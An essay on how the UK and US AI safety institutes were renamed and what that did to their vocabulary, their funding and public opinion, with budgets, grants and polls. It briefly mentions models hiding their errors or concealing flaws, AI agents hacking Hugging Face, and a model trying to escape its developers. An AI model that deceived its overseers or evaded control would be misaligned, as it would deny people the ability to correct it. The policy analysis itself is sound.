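American officials have restricted the vocabulary more than British ones. According to Rachovitsa, NIST told scientists who work with CAISI to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. Officials kept the word "bias" but used it to mean political slant. An executive order calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a requirement that a system could meet while still discriminating against women.

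CAISI's latest name includes "Super Intelligence", the term that Trump's order of 29 September 2026 substituted for "AI" without changing the legal definition. Someone who judged the centre only by its names would conclude that it turned from safety to commerce in 2025 and to superintelligent AI in 2026.

### The network and the consortium

Of the four bodies, the international network changed the least apart from its name. It kept all its members. They had been arguing about the name for some time, and Rachovitsa reports that the United States and Britain had earlier proposed a new one without success. The director of South Korea's institute responded to the tensions over the new British and American policies by saying, "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear." The United States had stayed out of the network's second and third joint testing exercises while "safety"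 was still in the name. The network may have changed its name to keep the Americans involved, though the official announcement doesn't give this reason.

The renamed network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice for outside organisations that test AI. It explains how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that two members with "safety" still in their names published related advice. The Singapore AI Safety Institute discussed how to test a whole product rather than only the model inside it. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute argued that testers should publish their aims and methods but hold back details that would help someone build a weapon or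 bypass a safeguard.

This kind of advice is as useful for measuring a model's bias as for measuring how much it helps with bioweapons, which is probably why ten members with different politics could agree on it. Members of a network devoted to measurement don't have to agree on which dangers matter most, but the network also gives them no reason to measure dangers that their own governments would rather ignore.

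NIST's consortium changed its purpose. More than 280 organisations had joined the original consortium to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI. The new one will also promote the adoption of AI and the use of American systems. Some of the earlier work continues, and NIST is restarting a group on chemical and biological security. The task group that works with IARPA has "Bias Effects" in its title, though it serves intelligence analysts.

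It is too early to compare the consortium's results, because NIST didn't expect activities to resume in earnest until August 2026. Outsiders won't learn much about what has changed from members, who have to sign an amended agreement that limits their public statements about the consortium to a paragraph written by NIST. The paragraph mentions "innovative and secure development and use of AI" but not the word "safety". Members also have to send NIST a draft of any opinion article before they publish it.

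### Models that the institute did not get to test

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over. That became a serious problem in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reports that Anthropic declined to submit the model.

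About two weeks later the problem had spread to OpenAI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the institute would not get to test either company's new models, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House had asked the companies to keep new models from the British until American officials had checked them, and quoted the reason as "Because they're American companies". It is unclear whether the White House also had a part in the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1.

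The American government soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with the British before release, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a softening of the American position on international AI safety. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had reportedly lobbied for the change. He was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models but wouldn't promise that the arrangement would last, saying that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) also notes that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let American officials review their models before release.

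Calling the institute a security body did not protect it from any of this. The name might even have weakened its position, because if a model's abilities are a matter of national security, the government of the country where it was built has an obvious reason to want to see them first. But there is no sign that the word "security" influenced the White House in September, and the companies would have been American under either name.

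The episode also shows how hard it would be to meet Khlaaf's demand for evaluators insulated from industry. The institute describes itself as an "independent technical partner to labs", but it depends on those labs for the models it tests. A company embarrassed by published results might withhold its next model. Parliament could remove that risk by requiring developers to submit models before selling them in Britain, but a British law would not stop the White House from asking American companies to wait.

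## What relabelling does to funding

AISI depends on AI companies for the models it tests, but it gets its budget from ministers, who could spend the money on many other things. A name can affect how much they give and what outside researchers propose when they apply for some of it. These effects depend on decisions by several people, any of whom can prevent them.

### From a name to a project

Suppose the imaginary team that tests whether language models hide their errors needs money for another two years. It must first decide where to apply, because public money is divided into separate budgets. In a May 2026 budget memorandum to Parliament, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses AISI, explained that officials must assign each budget to a single heading even when the spending serves several purposes (DSIT, 2026). AI shares a heading with broadband and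 the media regulator, while some work on cyber resilience draws on "Integrated Security budgets". If the team calls its work AI safety, it will probably apply to a science funder or a charity, but calling it AI security may also allow an official with security money to consider it.

The fund a researcher applies to largely determines who judges the application. Machine-learning academics would ask whether the experiments are new. A charity worried about extinction would ask whether the findings will hold for much more powerful models. Security officials would ask who could exploit a model that hides its errors, and how soon they could have a tool to detect one. The academics would be satisfied with a good paper, but the officials might expect a list of faults that developers had fixed by the end of the year.

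Applicants notice what reviewers like. If the security officials praise the coding test and ignore the retraining test, the team may replace the retraining test next time with one in which a hacker tells the model to conceal a flaw. It may then hire someone who knows about hacking rather than training. After a few rounds, the team's scope has narrowed without any minister ordering it.

Grant size also affects which research gets funded. AISI opened its first fund under the new name in March 2025, with £5 million in total and at most £200,000 per project, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. That is enough for 25 projects at the maximum, and grants of this size suit a short experiment on an existing model better than a long attempt to build a new kind of AI. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the fund was also for research on "ensuring human oversight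 over autonomous systems", so applicants could still propose work on loss of control despite the new name.

### Who pays

Open Philanthropy, the best-known charitable funder of work on existential risk from AI, became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its AI programme, once called "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", is now "Navigating Transformative AI". In February 2025, the funder invited proposals for technical AI safety research and planned to give out about $40 million over five months. Because its money comes from private fortunes, it can pay for research on human extinction without persuading a finance ministry that the subject is respectable.

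Government science budgets are much larger, but little of the money is for safety. The government announced in *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, had committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years. That is nearly seven times what AISI was due to receive over the same period, but it also covers uses of AI in medicine and on the railways. A safety researcher might have a better chance of UKRI funding with a project labelled "reliable AI" than with one labelled "safety" or "security", but would compete with everyone else who works on AI.

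AI companies do much of their safety work in-house, which makes their spending hard to compare with a grant budget. As a rough guide to the scale, Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment". If each cost £300,000 a year, an assumed but plausible figure, the total would be £150 million, or two and a half times AISI's planned annual budget. The companies would pay for most of this work whatever it was called, because it makes their products easier to sell.

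### Britain's £200 million and £500 million

In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office said that the Budget had put "another £500 million" behind testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. It didn't itemise either sum, and its description makes it look as though £700 million had gone into making AI safe.

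The £200 million could refer to AISI or to the Government Cyber Action Plan. The June 2025 Spending Review gave AISI £240 million from £2 billion set aside for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The government had published that plan, which is mainly about economic growth, a month before the institute became a "security" body. The Government Cyber Action Plan had £210 million in funding, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). The prime minister's statement mentions the £200 million in a passage about cyberattacks, so the cyber plan fits at least as well as AISI.

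AISI's own budget is clearer. In its spending plans of October 2025, DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for 2025–26 and then £60 million a year until 2029–30, "to maintain current operations". With inflation at 2%, the 2029–30 allocation would be worth about £55 million in 2025–26 prices, roughly a sixth less than the 2025–26 budget. Renaming the institute had not led officials to plan for its growth.

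The increase came with the 2026 Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four of the items in the table below. Koopman (2026) reports the agentic unit and the money for public services in *Budget 2026*.

| Budget item | £ million | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | A £100 million laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, plus surveillance and medical countermeasures |
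| AI Security Institute | 120 | Testing new AI systems, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | AI tools that find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | AI agents that improve cyber defences, including a £25 million fund for British firms |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | Detecting and responding to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls |
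| Cyber security in public services | 24 | Hospitals, schools and local authorities |
| Total | 479 | |

The total is close to £500 million, so these are probably the items the prime minister meant. The match isn't certain, because the statement didn't mention biosecurity, and without it the list adds up to only £314 million. Koopman's headline figure of more than £700 million for the Budget alone differs because it includes money for British technology firms.

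AISI gets a quarter of the £479 million. AISI and the agentic unit, which deals with something close to loss of control, together get a third. The rest mostly pays for protecting people against attackers and germs, often by using AI as a tool, and a government could have funded nearly all of it without knowing about misalignment.

The £120 million equals half of AISI's four-year settlement. If the institute spent it evenly over the last three years of the settlement, its annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million. The Treasury said the money would pay for tests, research and standards, and didn't reserve any of it for alignment.

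### The Alignment Project

AISI had already shown that a body with "security" in its name could fund alignment research. Its Alignment Project started in July 2025 with a little over £15 million for outside researchers. By February 2026, when it announced its first awards, new partners had brought the total to £27 million (AI Security Institute, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, about a fifth.

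The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications to its Alignment Project, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its staff assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the team's ability, then shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and averaged roughly £450,000. That average was more than twice the maximum grant from the fund AISI had opened four months before the project began.

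Several of the winning projects would seem out of place in a programme about hackers. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The developers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, so that it has less incentive to deceive anyone. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in line, including what a system should remember and forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer a model away from misaligned solutions.

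None of these researchers had to present their work as research on crime. The call for proposals had "alignment" in its title, people who understood alignment ran the selection, and the parent body's name hardly mattered. This suggests that applicants respond to the name of the fund, and that a government can rename an institute without changing what researchers propose, as long as the institute's staff can still name and design their own programmes.

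The project's backers don't all have the same fears, which is evidence for separation by reason. They include charities and investors concerned with AI safety, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Safe AI Fund, but also Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Anthropic, UKRI and the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes. British ministers have also given more than one reason for it. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the government said the project, which comprises 60 grants, would encourage public confidence in AI "as it rewires public services". A month later, a minister cited the same project alongside research on whether AI could evade human control, in an answer to Parliament on national security reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

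But money raised this way may not last. In February 2026 AISI promised to open another round that summer. According to the project's website, applications are now closed and AISI is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. AISI gives no reason there, but a researcher who had hired staff in the hope of a second grant would be in trouble whether the cause was a new priority, a tight budget or a shortage of people to run the competition.

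Some sympathetic critics would rather AISI didn't award grants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that its technical staff are its most critical asset and that it should avoid "becoming a research funder". They want it to work with ARIA, the government agency for high-risk research, to develop research agendas on subjects such as tracing what AI agents do. Their worry is reasonable, since the institute has little more than 100 technical staff and 800 applications to read. But the fund worked because those staff could tell promising alignment projects from fashionable ones, and an ordinary research council might not have people who can.

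### What the American figures can show

The effect of renaming on funding is harder to judge in the American case. Congress allowed the US AI Safety Institute up to $10 million for the 2024 financial year, a small fraction of the British budget. When Lutnick turned it into CAISI the following year, his statement listed six tasks but gave no funding figure. Longterm Wiki counted six technical teams and 17 assignments at the centre in 2026, but those counts indicate its workload rather than its budget. An agency can take on more work without more money by borrowing staff from elsewhere in government, using models and computing time supplied by companies, or doing each task less well.

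A proper comparison would set CAISI's appropriation for each year since 2024 beside its staff numbers, staff on loan and free computing. It would also have to separate CAISI from the rest of NIST, since a transfer between two NIST offices can look like growth.

### Did the name bring the money?

In Britain, the timing counts against the idea that renaming the institute brought it more money. The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that October its planned budget for the years ahead was slightly lower. In May 2026 DSIT reported that the Treasury had provided nothing beyond the Spending Review settlement. The extra £120 million came twenty months after the renaming.

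The events of the year before the Budget might have led any finance minister to find money, whatever the institute was called. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems, some of which experts had missed for over two decades, according to *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026). AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also mention agents hacking governments, and terrorists trying to weaponise language models. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham used to explain why such protection matters, came about a month after the Budget, so it can't have been a cause.

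The name may still have helped slightly. The Treasury listed AISI's money under the heading "AI Security", next to cyber defence and biosecurity, and an institute with "security" in its name fits easily into such a list. An AI Safety Institute might have got, say, £80 million instead of £120 million, or the Treasury might have changed the heading to "AI safety" and paid the same amount. Koopman's report on the Budget did describe the package as funding for "AI safety".

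Comparing countries could narrow this down. Canada and Singapore kept "safety" in the names of their institutes while facing the same cyberattacks and the same faster models as countries that dropped the word. Suppose, with invented figures, that budgets rose by 50% at institutes that dropped it and by 40% at those that kept it. At most ten percentage points would then be due to the name, and some of that would be due to the policy changes that usually accompany a new name. With so few institutes, one government's unusually generous budget could produce the whole difference.

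An experiment on reviewers would give a cleaner answer. A funder could take 40 real proposals, write three versions of each that differ only in calling the work AI safety, AI security or AI control, and send the versions at random to several hundred reviewers who don't know about the comparison. If the "security" versions scored higher, the label would have to be the cause. The funder could run the test separately with academics, security officials and charity staff, who may well disagree. These tests would measure only how reviewers react to a name. To find out whether a name changes the research itself, the funder would also have to announce the same grants under different titles to randomly chosen universities, and see whether those invited to work on "security" stopped proposing projects like the retraining test.

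## What the names do to public and political opinion

Public opinion matters to AI research because the politicians who fund it have to win elections. People who want to separate the technical field from existential risk often warn that talk of extinction puts voters off and draws attention away from the harms AI already does. Researchers have tested the claim about attention fairly well. The evidence that talk of extinction puts voters off is weaker. There is almost no evidence on how the names "safety", "security" and "control" affect opinion.

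### Attention to present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

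Participants then rated several harms. In Study 1 they rated how capable AI was of causing each one, but the question mixed capability with likelihood, so Hoes and Gilardi added separate questions about how likely a harm was within ten years and how much it would matter. The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

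| Rating | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

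The last three rows give little sign that talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms. Only one effect is negative, a drop of about a twentieth of the scale that narrowly missed significance. Study 3 was larger and didn't find this drop, but it had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain. In every group of Study 3, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, including those who had just read about catastrophe.

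This is good evidence about individuals, but ratings don't require trade-offs. A participant can give every harm eight out of ten, while a minister with time for one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether funding and regulatory attention are diverted. Hoes also qualified the finding in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

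The claim about institutions is harder to prove. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps. One version holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which then distract from present harms. Supporting this version requires showing that investment rose, that the talk caused the rise, and that the investment did distract from those harms. The investment may instead have led to the talk, since ChatGPT could have brought in the money and the pace of development could then have made more people worry about extinction.

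The British institute doesn't fit the complaint well either. Its remit included bias in 2023, when warnings of extinction were prominent, and ministers dropped bias only when they turned to security and growth. However, one institute is too little evidence to judge the complaint.

### Whether extinction puts people off

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition.

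Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most parts of the population, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is the wrong theme for mobilising the public. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond poorly to dangers they can't connect to their own lives, though they acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations on AI. Their ranking of six themes does support choosing jobs when a campaign has room for only one message. It doesn't show that the extinction message repels anyone, because one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. Testing for that requires a control group. Hoes and Gilardi had one, and instead of a backlash they found that catastrophic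 headlines made people slightly more worried about catastrophe.

A pilot study by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compared "safe" with "extinction" more directly. About 1,400 American adults rated how much they liked movements that promote giving resources to various causes. For AI, half read "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation". The others read about preventing threats from advanced AI "which could threaten the extinction of humanity". People generally preferred the milder descriptions, but the difference varied widely by cause and disappeared for pandemics, even though the stronger description mentioned the possible "destruction of humanity". Rethink Priorities suggests that Covid-19 may have made such language seem less alarmist.

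If that is right, people's reactions to talk of extinction depend partly on what they have already seen happen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) supports this. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a script as they listen. The July 2026 script backed up its warnings of catastrophe by citing AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and the warnings of catastrophe no longer sounded like fearmongering to them.

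Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, for example by admitting in the second version that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but an incident could plausibly persuade people who distrust the executives. If so, message tests from before the summer of 2026, including the one by Trippenbach and colleagues, may underestimate how well a warning about loss of control works now.

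Participants in the July groups supported all six policies in the script, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. This result matters more than the previous one for whether the technical field can be separated from existential risk.

### The names themselves

None of these studies compares people's responses to texts that differ only in the name they use. The two descriptions in the AI pilot differ in several ways. For example, only the milder one mentions regulation.

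Rethink Priorities came closer to the right design in another pilot, with about 2,100 Americans. Some participants read a description of work on pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to civilisation. The researchers randomly labelled this work either "existential risk reduction" or "global catastrophic risk reduction". Researchers could repeat the experiment with "AI safety", "AI security" and "AI control" at little cost.

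They might get results like that pilot's, in which people who saw only a name usually rated it lower than people who saw a description did, mainly because more of them stayed neutral. Many probably didn't know what the name meant. Voters who have never heard of the AI Security Institute are unlikely to have strong feelings about its old name.

There is no sign that the British public disliked the word "safety". In a third pilot, about 1,200 British adults rated "AI safety", shown with a description, at 6.00 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.95 for "global catastrophic risk reduction" and 4.75 for "longtermism". Peter Kyle said the institute's new name fitted what the public expected. The pilot did not include "AI security", which might have scored even higher.

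### Polls and their wording

Polls in 2026 show wide support for keeping AI under control. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

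These answers are compatible with the message test in which existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose in that test, while the AP-NORC poll let them call every goal important. AP-NORC's respondents were about as likely to want protection for workers as human control of AI.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full text of questions that 1,007 likely voters answered in June. The institute recruited these voters from panels of people who sign up to take surveys, which makes the sample less reliable than AP-NORC's randomly recruited panel.

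| What the question proposed | Arguments given | All | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing models for "national security risks" such as help with bioweapons | For and against | 59% | 56% | 65% |
| "Formal safety review for advanced AI models" | For and against | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| "Strong cybersecurity protections" against foreign governments | For and against | 70% | 65% | 71% |
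| Action by Congress on the "serious risk of losing control" | None against | 84% | 87% | 82% |
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | None against | 86% | 88% | 83% |

The table doesn't show that people prefer "control" to "safety" or "safety" to "security", because the questions differed in more than the name. The two most popular proposals were worded as statements to agree or disagree with, and people tend to agree with a statement when they're given no reason not to. The statement about Congress also presented the risk as serious before proposing what to do about it. The national-security question used both "security" and "safety", since it ended by asking about "government safety testing".

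The differences between the parties are more informative. *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute's report on the same poll, notes that Republicans supported security proposals more than Democrats did. The poll had only about 340 respondents from each party, so sampling error could explain the nine-point gap on national-security testing. But the gap on export controls was eleven points, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people. Security probably appeals somewhat more to the American right, though the reason could be the dangers the word brings to mind rather than the word itself.

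The alternative offered in a poll question can matter far more than the label. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on more powerful AI, 63% chose the ban. Only 21% chose it when the alternative was "regulatory guardrails". International cooperation is another example. In a May Fox News poll, six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently rather than coordinate with other countries. In an AI Policy Institute poll a month later, 49% of Republicans supported working with other countries on "shared safety standards" and 33% opposed it.

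None of the questions in the table mentions extinction. The best-known wording that does is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", which also compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In a YouGov poll that year, 70% of American voters agreed with it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports 59% agreement and 26% disagreement. The most common objection among those who disagreed was that other problems mattered more.

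Most people who agree with such a sentence don't seem to think about it much. When Rethink Priorities surveyed British adults about threats to human survival, an estimated 9% named AI and 58% named climate change. Blue Rose Research (2026) found in January that Americans ranked AI 29th in importance out of 39 issues, though it had risen more than any other issue over the past year. A politician could therefore read all these polls correctly and conclude that few votes depend on AI.

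### Lawmakers who heard the blunt version

ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, tells lawmakers directly that the technology could cause human extinction. The group says it has briefed more than 150 British lawmakers this way and won the support of 112.

Alfour, who devised the campaign, explains the thinking behind it in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), arguing that most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. In Alfour's view, policy organisations worry too much about looking respectable because they act as if they had to persuade people who already know the argument. Alfour thinks the main job is to inform people.

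At least 112 politicians were willing to have their names attached to the campaign, which counts against the idea that no serious politician will listen to talk of extinction. But a lawmaker can sign a statement without giving up anything. A vote for a bill that the lawmaker's party leaders oppose, or one that would deprive a constituency of a data centre, would show much stronger support.

The success rate is also hard to interpret. If every supporter came from a briefing, up to three-quarters of those briefed signed. But lawmakers who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation. Even if all 112 sat in the House of Commons, they would make up about 17% of its 650 members. There is also no comparison group that heard a milder briefing. ControlAI could create one by offering half of the remaining lawmakers a briefing on "AI security"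 and the other half a briefing on extinction, then comparing how many in each half accepted, signed and later voted for a bill.

The dial tests only partly support Alfour. Most participants hadn't heard about Hugging Face, and learning about it changed their minds, so ignorance was an obstacle. But the conservatives in the July groups had been told of the executives' warnings and remained unconvinced, because they needed a reason to believe what they heard.

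### Can extinction hold a coalition together?

A few hundred sympathetic lawmakers might be enough to start a debate, but passing a law that rich companies oppose usually takes a larger movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that fear of extinction alone can't build one. Its example is a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing groups for the campaign Humans First, expects the large protests to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. McCoy attributes both these problems and the danger of extinction to a few investors and executives who hold great power and answer to nobody.

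Transformer backs this up with a Seismic Foundation poll in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI. Two of the people behind *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, including its lead author, work for the same foundation, so the poll and the message test aren't fully independent. But Hoes and Gilardi, who had no such connection, also found that people worry more about immediate harms, as did Third Way's *Proceed with caution*, a survey of 1,000 registered voters.

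Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. Leicht fears that a movement covering many issues would drop existential risk during negotiations, and that demands which draw crowds, such as a halt to data centres, often make poor policy. Leicht thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. John Sherman's case shows how that might happen. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him about two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement, because clips had surfaced in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the wording.

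Trippenbach and colleagues take Leicht's worry seriously but think a coalition could still reduce catastrophic risk. Public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for instance, might lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors could later use the same powers on a model that tries to escape its developers. But they concede that legislators might stop at age limits and parental controls, which would do nothing about such a model.

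The message campaigners need depends on the law they want. If they want testing, incident reports and off switches, the dial tests suggest they can win support without mentioning extinction. A ban on more powerful AI is harder to justify by pointing to job losses or bad chatbots, and voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred guardrails to a ban by three to one. ControlAI's bluntness about extinction therefore suits its goal, but a group that wanted only better testing would have less reason to copy it.

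### "Safety" and the Trump administration

In Washington, the word "safety" became tied to a dispute about regulation. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety rules at the Paris summit in February 2025. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios he was concerned that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, as they had social media moderation. Four months after the summit, the Commerce Department complained of censorship when it renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

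On 14 September 2026, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. By early November he had ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" and was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

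Trump's distinction between guardrails and regulation resembles what Engagious heard from conservatives, who accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. It also commits him to little, since a guardrail could be anything from a company's promise to a test required by law. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about firmer "regulatory guardrails," which would have forced companies to prevent their models from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control, and 77% of Republicans preferred them to no regulation.

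There is no good evidence that a change of vocabulary softened Trump's position. The hack of Hugging Face, the warnings from company staff in September, and public opinion are more likely causes. Only 31% of adults in the AP-NORC poll approved of how he was dealing with AI. His remarks do show that a politician can dismiss the fear of extinction and still accept some of the measures that people with that fear are asking for.
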